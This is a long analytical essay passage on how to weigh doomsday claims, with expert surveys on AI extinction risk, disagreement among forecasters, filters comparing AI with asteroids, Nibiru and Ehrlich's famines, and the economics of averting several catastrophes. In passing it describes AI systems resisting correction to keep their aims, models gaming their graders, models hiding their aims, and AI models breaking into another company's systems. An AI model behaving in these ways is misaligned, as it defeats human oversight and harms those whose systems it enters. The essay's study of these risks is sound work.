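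Rating evidence and agreement separately is useful because a group can have one without the other. The elders agree completely but have no evidence, while scientists who have done many good studies may still disagree because the results conflict.

The scale does not require an event to have happened before. In 2021 the IPCC reported that if emissions stayed very high, it could not rule out a rise in sea level approaching two metres by 2100. It had low confidence in this figure because scientists understand the ice sheets poorly. Under its guidance, authors should present findings with so little confidence only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they include them. Authors can therefore include a danger because the stakes are high, but high stakes do not raise their confidence in the finding.

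### What AI experts say

The best-known figures on extinction come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. They asked the participants to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each participant also answered one of three questions that were more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

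A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, it included 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 89 experts. They worked through four stages between June and October 2022, with incentives to predict accurately and to persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June of that year. The survey asked about a wider category of disaster, in which AI directly causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. Forecasters gave one answer for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

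| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, with no time limit | 5% |
| 661 AI authors, 2023 | The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| 655 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
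| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The median in the second row is higher than in the first, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. The groups were also closer than the medians suggest. In the first group 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, and in the second 51% did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so going from just under half to just over half was enough to double the median.

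The 2026 figures include disasters that would kill only a tenth of humanity, so each expert's estimate for extinction should be lower, perhaps much lower. The figures therefore don't show that experts have become more worried about extinction. They are more useful for seeing how experts rank the dangers. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI.

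Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats did not dominate the answers. This is compatible with the figures from Grace and colleagues, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something nearer. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

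### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) used a survey to find out what lies behind experts' differing estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He received 111 responses, from about 10% of the people invited. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme at which Field did the work. Opinions fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

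Field also asked whether respondents knew some basic ideas of AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that systems with very different aims will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

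That may be so, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinions. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what a thorough education would do, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the argument.

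The people in the tournament had heard it. They argued for months with money at stake, and few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up, in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. They still disagreed widely at the end, and much of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works that had little to do with AI.

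Better evidence might still reduce disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that the speakers differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Definitions and values mattered more in debates about AI companions. Experiments can't settle whether a machine can be a true friend, but people can learn more about whether a model hides its aims or how fast automated research speeds up. Even the people closest to the work disagree on those questions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 25 leading researchers interviewed at AI companies and universities were divided over whether AI would start improving itself at a runaway pace, how soon, and how dangerous that would be.

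### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as insurers do. Statisticians call these cases a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

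A forecaster who has no similar cases can use a theory. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two thirds, because he had worked out that the man was searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody understands AI that well. Some researchers predict when AI will reach human level by assuming that it needs as many computations as a brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

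That leaves judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons people in the tournament gave and found ordinary speculation. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that the difference is invisible on a graph. Track records can't settle which of them to believe, as the example of forecasters F and G shows.

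Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are not reliable forecasters, but they point out that the average of many rough guesses is sometimes quite accurate. This works when the errors are independent and cancel out. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of an average of n guesses, compared with that of a single guess, is:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If the 2,778 respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, an invented figure, their answers would give only about as much information as those of three independent guessers. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues could easily have errors that correlated.

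Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that governments have to guess anyway. A minister who decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is guessing how much good and harm it will do, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the minister's unstated one. She recommends treating these people's guesses as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful study.

Stating probabilities as numbers also makes it easier to see disagreements that would be missed in words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways. The story supports using numbers at least as well, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how alarming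 her view was.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two are in no position to say that restricting AI would probably increase it. They answer a similar point in a note, arguing that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify the estimates they rely on. This is a reasonable rule for bans, but a much weaker argument against paying for research.

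Another reader argued that estimates of AI risk lack a baseline, a problem that better forecasting would not solve. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody does anything about it. There is no equivalent estimate for AI, because people have to build it, and making it do what they want is part of building a good product. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% has already made assumptions about how careful companies and governments will be, so the figure isn't the risk of doing nothing.

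Forecasters can also check the predictions that have come due. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Progress in AI surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. On average, they had given a probability of 9.7% to the advances that happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

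This is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts in the 2026 survey thought that rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely as slow progress would, so someone who expected slow progress in 2022 probably gave too low a figure by their own reasoning. It is only a modest reason, because predicting test scores is very different from predicting whether people would survive what comes afterwards. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and the institute plans to see whether people who do well on them hold different views about extinction (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

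The two groups gave similar forecasts for a smaller danger. In 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Some forecasters expected such disasters to lead governments to act before anything far worse could happen.

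### Who becomes an expert

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the figures are too high because of who gives them. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear the change will be for the worse. Forecasting as a hobby attracts people from effective altruism, many of whom already worry about extinction. The effect is clearest among safety researchers, who averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) when Field asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.27. Hardly anyone would devote a career to a danger they thought imaginary, so agreement among safety researchers that the danger is real is weak evidence for it.

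Surveys can also be biased if sceptics don't answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in Grace and colleagues' survey after reading the questions, because he thought they promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection.

Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found that among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

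This is a good answer to the charge that worried activists produced the result. But people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same figure as the whole group, so perhaps 5% is what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In the institute's research, the public's estimates of the risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of very improbable events. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers are less easily swayed because they are used to numbers, and they note that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures. That could be because thinking about the risks makes people more worried, or because worried people think about them more.

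Selection can also make the figures too low. Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous to build may leave the field or never enter it, and a survey of people who publish AI research will miss them. Those who stay depend on AI for their salaries, and those at companies often own shares that would lose value if governments restricted the technology. In Field's sample, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that others overstate the risks, but only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be chance.

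Financial interests can favour warnings as well as reassurance. A company may profit from the impression that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, or from safety rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This makes it hard to know how to correct for financial interests, even for someone who is sure they matter.

The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the industry. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that a senior colleague then gave that estimate. Somebody who gives up a well-paid job over a danger is probably sincere about it. But people who worried about AI safety founded Anthropic and hired others who shared the worry, so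 warnings from its staff are not independent of one another.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents, or about 1,570 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even with the worst possible response bias, where everyone who ignored the invitation thought the chance was lower, these people would make up about 8% of those contacted. The concern may not be typical of AI researchers, but it extends well beyond a few eccentrics.

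### What to do with a divided field

The claim that AI will probably cause extinction would fail a test that required general agreement among experts. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and published in January 2025 with the backing of some 30 governments, found that experts' views on losing control of AI varied greatly. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

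On the IPCC's scale, the evidence that AI could cause human extinction is limited and the agreement is low, so confidence in any particular probability should be low or very low. A panel that followed the IPCC's guidance would normally not give a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reach much the same conclusion. They cite work in which confidence in a forecast depends partly on how sound its evidence is and how narrow the range of reasonable opinion is, and they think AI forecasts do badly on both. Disagreement is a good reason to leave out a probability, but it is a much weaker reason to leave out the danger, since the same guidance lets a panel report a danger in which it has little confidence if the concern is great enough, as the IPCC did with the ice sheets.

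Requiring agreement before anyone investigates would also be self-defeating. Experts usually come to agree about a new danger because somebody has investigated it. A few dissenters, or an industry willing to pay for some, could block an investigation indefinitely.

The opposite policy, of investigating whatever any expert fears, would bring back the floodgates objection. Suppose that a fifth of the experts on some danger put it at 10% and the rest at one in a million. An outsider who can't tell which experts are right might weight them all equally and get an average of about 2%. The majority's confidence barely affects that average. By the same arithmetic, if one scientist in a thousand were certain that the world was about to end, everyone should put the chance at 0.1% or more, and almost any claim probably has at least one scientist who believes it.

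So the size of the minority can't be the only test. It also matters whether its members work on the subject, whether they reached their views separately, and whether their colleagues think their reasons deserve an answer. AI researchers agree much more about whether the concerns deserve an answer than they do about probabilities. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents held both opinions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, while 55% of those asked a different question thought that people's fears about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

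Agreement has been weaker on more costly measures. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% of respondents said a slower rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current rate and 39% a faster one. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so opinion may have moved less than the figures suggest.

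## The filters applied side by side to AI and other doomsday claims

According to the logical version of the floodgates objection, only a track record can separate credible doomsday claims from the rest. Two claims about objects from space cast doubt on this. Astronomers expect a large asteroid to hit the Earth eventually. In 1995 Nancy Lieder of Wisconsin began warning of an encounter with a hidden planet, which believers came to call Nibiru. She said aliens had told her about it through an implant in her brain. Neither disaster has happened in recorded history, yet hardly anyone has trouble telling which claim is more credible.

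Lieder warned that the planet would pass closest on 27 May 2003 and stop the Earth's rotation for 5.9 days. When nothing happened, she called the date a "white lie" to fool the establishment and refused to reveal the real one. Other believers settled on 21 December 2012, when a long cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. NASA's *Beyond 2012* pointed out that astronomers would have been tracking such a planet for at least ten years, and that by then anyone could have seen it with the naked eye. Its gravity would also have disturbed the orbits of other planets. The claim was still popular, and the NASA scientist David Morrison found more than 175 books about the 2012 doomsday on Amazon.

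By 2012 the claim had already failed a track-record test, because its first predicted date had passed. Astronomers could test it even before that date by checking the sky and the orbits.

### Seven claims and five filters

The table below applies the filters to seven claims. It adds specificity as a filter, which means saying what will happen clearly enough that people can find out if the claim is wrong. The climate row is about warming severe enough to end civilisation.

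| Claim | Specificity | Mechanism | Observed preconditions | Fit with science | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | High | Well understood | Craters and many known asteroids, but no large one on course | Good | High |
| Nibiru collision, 2012 | High, with a date | Impossible as described | None | Contradicts it | High that it is false |
| Collider strangelets | High | Four doubtful steps | None | Not excluded, but unlikely | High that the risk is negligible |
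| Harm from 5G | Low | None credible | More masts, no established harm | Poor | High that the fear is unfounded |
| Grey goo | Medium | Doubling understood, machine not | None | Doubtful | High that an accident is very unlikely |
| Climate collapse | Medium | Strong for warming, weaker for collapse | Strong for warming | Good | High on warming, divided on collapse |
| Loss of control over AI | Medium | Partial | Several, with limited harm | Not excluded | Divided |

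If the logical version were right, the rows would look alike. They don't, although several entries are open to dispute.

Specificity makes a claim easier to test without making it more likely to be true. The Nibiru claim is as specific as the asteroid claim, which is why people could refute it so thoroughly.

Taken literally, a requirement that a danger's preconditions be accumulating would exclude asteroids, the best-established danger in the table. By 2012 NASA had established that no asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs threatened the Earth. Smaller ones could still end civilisation, but the danger isn't growing. The same requirement would admit 5G, because the number of masts keeps rising.

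The climate collapse claim also has a weak last step, from extreme warming to the end of civilisation. Wagner and Weitzman (2015) define a planetary catastrophe as eventual warming of more than 6°C and put the chance of it at about 10% on the path the world was then following. They note that when the air last held as much carbon dioxide as today, over three million years ago, the seas were up to 20 metres higher. This is good evidence about ice and oceans, but no civilisation existed then, so the geological record can't show whether one would survive. The climate claim is stronger than the AI claim mainly because its early steps rest on well-tested physics.

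Wagner and Weitzman also considered robots taking over the world and thought the probability "very, very small". The only reason they gave was that it had never happened, whereas for strangelets they could at least cite physicists' upper bounds. They were judging robots by track record, and that judgment has held up poorly. A table like this one should be dated, because its entries can change. In 2015, "none" would have been a defensible entry for AI's observed preconditions. Since then, AI has taken over part of AI research, and OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems.

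### The AI row, filled in twice

A sceptic and an advocate could agree about nearly all the evidence on AI and still fill in the row differently:

| Filter | Sceptic | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Low: no date, and "catastrophe" can mean almost anything | Medium: the steps are clear, and people can test several of them now |
| Mechanism | A story with its last steps missing | A general argument that holds for almost any aim a system might have |
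| Observed preconditions | Software faults that people contained | The early steps of the predicted sequence |
| Fit with science | No law forbids it, but no law forbids most inventions of this kind | No law forbids it, and brains show that intelligence is physically possible |
| Expert agreement | Divided, with worried people over-represented | Divided, but many informed people see a serious risk |

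The sceptic has a point about specificity. As Swoboda and colleagues observe, people on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Advocates also have two separate routes to extinction in mind. In one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it. In the other, an AI system pursues aims of its own. The claim that AI will somehow destroy humanity is more likely to be true than a claim about either route alone, but it is much harder to test.

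Each side can also strengthen its case by choosing which claim the row assesses. The Hugging Face attack comes close to settling the claim that people will lose control of some AI systems for a while, but it is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone. The row in the first table concerns a lasting loss of control, which lies between those two claims. A row for extinction would have lower entries for mechanism and preconditions.

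Defining terms is less likely to resolve the dispute about mechanism. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Advocates reply with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A system might likewise pursue what its makers specified instead of what they wanted, and it would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from pursuing its original aims.

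This reply shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, since a swindler can understand a victim's wishes, but it doesn't show that training will produce bad ones. The experiments in which models learned to please their grader give the advocate a little evidence but leave most of the question open, so "partial" seems a fair entry.

Even the sceptic's row for AI is much better than Nibiru's, because the AI claim doesn't conflict with established science and some experts take the danger seriously. A critic can therefore reject the advocate's conclusions without claiming that nobody can tell AI researchers from street preachers.

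### Ehrlich's famines

AI's row is less reassuring to advocates because at least one false alarm has done as well. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife Anne. It predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Two years later Ehrlich told CBS News that the planet's capacity to support humanity would break down within 15 years.

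Someone who applied the five filters in 1968 would have struggled to reject Ehrlich's warning of famine. He had named a decade and a rough number of deaths, although he also wrote that his scenarios were possibilities and not predictions. His mechanism was that populations in poor countries were growing by a fixed percentage each year, and he thought food production could not keep up. Nothing in biology ruled out a famine, and the preconditions were visible. McPherson's *Action to Avert the Population-Food Crisis* put India's 1968 population at 523 million, its food supply at about 2,110 calories per person per day, and its population doubling time at 28 years.

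Nor was Ehrlich alone. McPherson compared three recent books by people he considered well qualified:

- William and Paul Paddock, an agricultural scientist and a former diplomat, compared population growth to a locomotive speeding towards a mudslide and called the famines inevitable.
- Orville Freeman, the US secretary of agriculture, thought that people could defeat hunger but had at most 15 to 20 years to bring population and food into balance.
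- Max Millikan and David Hapgood, who drew on a conference of 44 experts, thought it would take a gigantic effort to feed everyone.

All of them regarded the next ten or twenty years as critical. Roger Pielke records in *How the Myth of the Population Bomb* that food experts and demographers also predicted massive famines. So it isn't enough to say that Ehrlich's expertise was in insects.

Smithsonian Magazine cites an estimate that four to five million people starved in the 1970s, mostly because of wars. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which includes only famines that killed more than 100,000 people, counts fewer than nine million famine deaths from 1970 to 2022. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant 200 million, the forecast for the 1970s was at least 40 times too high.

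One defence of the famine warnings is that they worked, because farmers adopted better seeds and governments acted. This may help Freeman, whose optimism depended on such efforts, but not Ehrlich, who had written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Pielke calls the averted famine a myth, since the data show no unusual surge of famine in the 1960s outside China. That is good evidence that no global famine had begun, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if harvests had stopped growing while the population doubled.

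The mechanism was also wrong about how famines happen. Too many people and too little food was a plausible cause, but it left out the steps that decided how many would die. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) explains that in modern times war and politics have mattered more than the total supply of food. During the Bangladesh famine of 1974, the food available per person did not fall, but floods made people expect a shortage, and on one account panic buying and speculation then drove up prices. Northern China had similar weather before its famines of the 1870s and the 1920s, but the first killed 9 to 13 million people and the second about half a million, partly because better transport allowed relief to arrive.

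In *The End of the Population Explosion*, the demographer Donald Bogue identified another gap at the time, complaining that his colleagues' prophecies all depended on the premise "If recent trends continue". In South Korea, the share of couples using birth control had risen in three years from almost nothing to 21% in cities and 14% in the countryside. Bogue was also right about food, doubting that the world as a whole would ever run short of it. But he then extrapolated too, from about five years of family planning, and his prediction that world population growth would be at or near zero by about 2000 was badly wrong.

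Arguments about AI can go wrong in both of these ways. Projections from AI's growing abilities to a takeover may leave out what people will do when systems start to misbehave, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain. But someone who expects people to respond in time may be relying on a few early successes, as Bogue did.

The alarm about population did harm. Smithsonian Magazine reports that India sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone, and that many states required sterilisation for access to water, ration cards or medical care. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns but not their brutality. Dorling (2026) says in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged these programmes and China's one-child policy, though he also credits it with helping to make contraception more widely available.

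Ehrlich also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon when the prices of all five raw materials he had picked fell instead of rising. Yet Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009), in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, called the book's basic message even more important than forty years earlier. They could still be right about the long run, but a forecaster who moves a deadline should give new evidence for the later one.

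### Warnings the filters would have stopped

Filters can also reject warnings that deserve attention. The claim that a rock from space could end civilisation is at the top of the table, but in 1790 it would have been near the bottom. It would have failed on both science and expert agreement, because many European scholars dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated a shower of stones at L'Aigle in Normandy in 1803.

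Nuclear weapons are a more troubling case, because so little time passed between the discovery of fission and the first bombs. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nobody knew of a suitable element, and Szilard failed to find one for years. A warning in 1934 that one bomb could destroy a city would have had a mechanism with a missing part, no observed preconditions and little expert support, much like the warning about grey goo. German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and less than seven years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

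Szilard's case is a reason to treat a low rating as provisional and to identify the discovery that would change it. Szilard needed an element that released enough neutrons, and the equivalent for grey goo would be a machine that could build copies of itself from ordinary soil and water. His case doesn't justify rating grey goo higher now, since most ideas with a missing part never work.

### Whether the filters are special pleading

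The filters were not designed to admit AI, which makes it less likely that people who fear AI simply chose the ones it passes. Manson was writing about the precautionary principle in general, Shue and Hopster about climate change, and the physicists about colliders.

The charge is stronger against the way people apply the filters. An advocate can quietly replace extinction with loss of control, or accept a mechanism with an assumption in place of its last step, as Meta does. A sceptic can demand a complete mechanism from AI and a partial one from climate change. To prevent this, people would have to settle several things before looking at the claim they care about:

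- the exact wording of each claim;
- what counts as passing each filter;
- how to combine the results; and
- which past warnings to use as a trial, including both false alarms and real dangers.

Medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance for the same reason, so that they can't choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. Here, somebody with no stake in the AI debate would select the past warnings, and raters would judge each one using only the evidence available at the time. The raters shouldn't know how the warnings turned out, so the organisers would have to disguise famous ones such as Ehrlich's or leave them out. Both sides would then have to accept the row that the rules produced for AI.

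A trial of this sort could estimate how often the filters make mistakes about famines, epidemics and damage to the environment. It couldn't include a correct forecast of human extinction, so some doubt would remain about whether the error rates carry over to extinction risks. People remember spectacular false alarms and warnings that proved correct better than the many that everyone ignored and that came to nothing, so the organisers would need to search old journals and newspapers systematically.

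### Whether track records return

Critics also reply that we trust mechanisms, theories and experts because they have been right before. If so, every filter is itself a track-record test, and the people who wanted unprecedented risks exempted from such tests are still relying on them.

The reply is that a method can have a track record even when the event it predicts has never happened. Before 1969 nobody had landed on the Moon, but engineers could plan the flight with laws of motion that had worked for planets and artillery shells. Astronomers used the same laws to reject the predicted collision with Nibiru, and they didn't need a list of earlier collision predictions that had failed.

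This reply shows that "track record" is ambiguous in the reductio. If it means a record of events like the one forecast, line 3 is false, because tests of mechanism and scientific fit separate Nibiru from asteroids without such a record. If it means any past success of the methods behind the forecast, line 3 may be true, but the exemption in line 1 is then far broader than advocates need. They need an exemption only from the complaint that the world has never ended before, not from every comparison with reasoning that people can check. The argument seems to work only if "track record" changes meaning between the two lines.

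Anyone who gives this reply must concede, however, that a method's record counts for less the further people apply it from the conditions in which it succeeded. Astronomers have calculated asteroid orbits thousands of times. AI researchers can test the early steps of the argument about AI, but the step to extinction depends on general reasoning about agents more capable than any that exist. That kind of reasoning has almost no record, and a good record for the other methods can't make up for this.

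People can also disagree about which method an argument uses. A critic might group the case for AI risk with Ehrlich's, as another example of scientists projecting a trend until it ends in disaster. An advocate might compare it with the 1974 warning about ozone, which came before anyone had seen the damage. This is a version of the problem of choosing similar cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor raised about extinction forecasts. Judging each step of the argument separately makes the problem more manageable. For example, the growth of automated research is a trend, but people can investigate by experiment whether models hide their aims.

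### Passing every filter or weighing them together

The filters' error rates depend on how people combine them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the five filters passes 80% of real dangers and 20% of false alarms, and that their errors are independent. If a claim must pass all five, a real danger has about a 33% chance of passing (0.8⁵), and a false alarm has about a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵).

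| Rule | Real dangers admitted, out of 5 | False alarms admitted, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all five filters | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Pass at least three | 4.7 | 58 |
| Pass at least one | 5.0 | 669 |

Requiring a claim to pass every filter removes nearly all the false alarms but misses two thirds of the real dangers. Requiring it to pass only one would admit too many false alarms. The middle rule admits 58 false alarms, which is few enough to investigate but far too many to ban something in response to each one.

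Counting how many filters a claim passes ignores that some failures are much worse than others. A claim that contradicts a theory as well tested as gravity has almost nothing left in its favour, but a claim that experts disagree about may still be right. Weighing the filters together allows for this difference. On the invented figures, the odds that a claim is real start at 5 to 995, and each filter multiplies them by four if the claim passes or divides them by four if it fails. A claim that passes all five filters then has about an 84% chance of being real, while one that passes three and fails two has about a 2% chance.

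The 84% figure assumes that the filters are independent, which they aren't. Experts believe in a danger partly because they accept its mechanism, so their agreement partly repeats the evidence for that mechanism. If all five filters always gave the same result, passing all five would be no stronger evidence than passing one, and the probability would be about 2%. Much of the support for Ehrlich's forecast overlapped in this way, because the experts and the mechanism relied on the same population projections.

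Weighing also makes it easier for people to favour the claims they like, because they can adjust the weights. A strict rule is harder to manipulate, but it would reject AI for its partial mechanism, climate collapse for its uncertain last step and perhaps even asteroids for their lack of accumulating preconditions. A reasonable compromise is to reject outright any claim that conflicts with science well tested under the relevant conditions, and to apply the other filters with weights fixed in advance. This would reject Nibiru immediately but keep loss of control over AI, with a probability that depends heavily on how much weight a partial mechanism deserves.

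## How much action a claim that passes can demand

Filters shorten the list of dangers, but the list may still be too long to act on. In the invented example of a thousand doomsday claims, about 63 passed at least three of the five filters. Whether 63 is too many depends on what people do about them. Spending $10 million a year to study each one would cost $630 million, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of world output. But if preventing each one took 2% of people's remaining consumption, preventing all 63 would leave them with 28% of what they consume now.

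### Why willingness to pay does not add up

In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask what a society should do when it faces several large catastrophes at once. They measure the benefit of preventing one by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up. The cost is the share it would actually have to give up. An ordinary cost-benefit test approves any project whose benefit exceeds its cost.

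In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen later unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today. Later it will be 1 if society prevents both, 0.5 if it prevents one and 0.25 if it prevents neither. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer.

If society does nothing, its total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Preventing one catastrophe for free would raise this to −3, and giving up 40% of consumption in both periods would bring it back to −5 (−3 ÷ 0.6). So society would give up at most 40% to prevent either one alone. Preventing both for free would raise welfare to −2, and giving up 60% would bring it back to −5 (−2 ÷ 0.4). So society would give up at most 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% you get by adding the two separate figures.

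Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35%. Each project passes the ordinary test, because 40% is more than 35%, but society does best by choosing only one:

| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5 |
| One | −3 ÷ 0.65 ≈ −4.62 |
| Both | −2 ÷ 0.65² ≈ −4.73 |

Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so the second sacrifice hurts them more than it would have done alone.

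For the general rule, Martin and Pindyck convert each willingness to pay *w* and each cost *τ* into changes in utility:

- 1 + B = (1 − w)^(1 − η)
- 1 + K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η)

Here η measures risk aversion and is 2 in the example above. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest score. A set's score is (1 + the sum of its benefit terms, B) divided by the product of its cost terms, (1 + K).

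The rule can give surprising results. Suppose that society would pay 50% to prevent catastrophe 1, which costs a third of consumption. It would pay 37.5% to prevent catastrophe 2 or catastrophe 3, each of which costs 20%. If η is 2, B is 1 for the first and 0.6 for each of the others, and K is 0.5 and 0.25:

| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 only | 2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33 |
| 2 only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 |
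| 1 and 2 | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 ≈ 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 ≈ 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 ≈ 1.37 |

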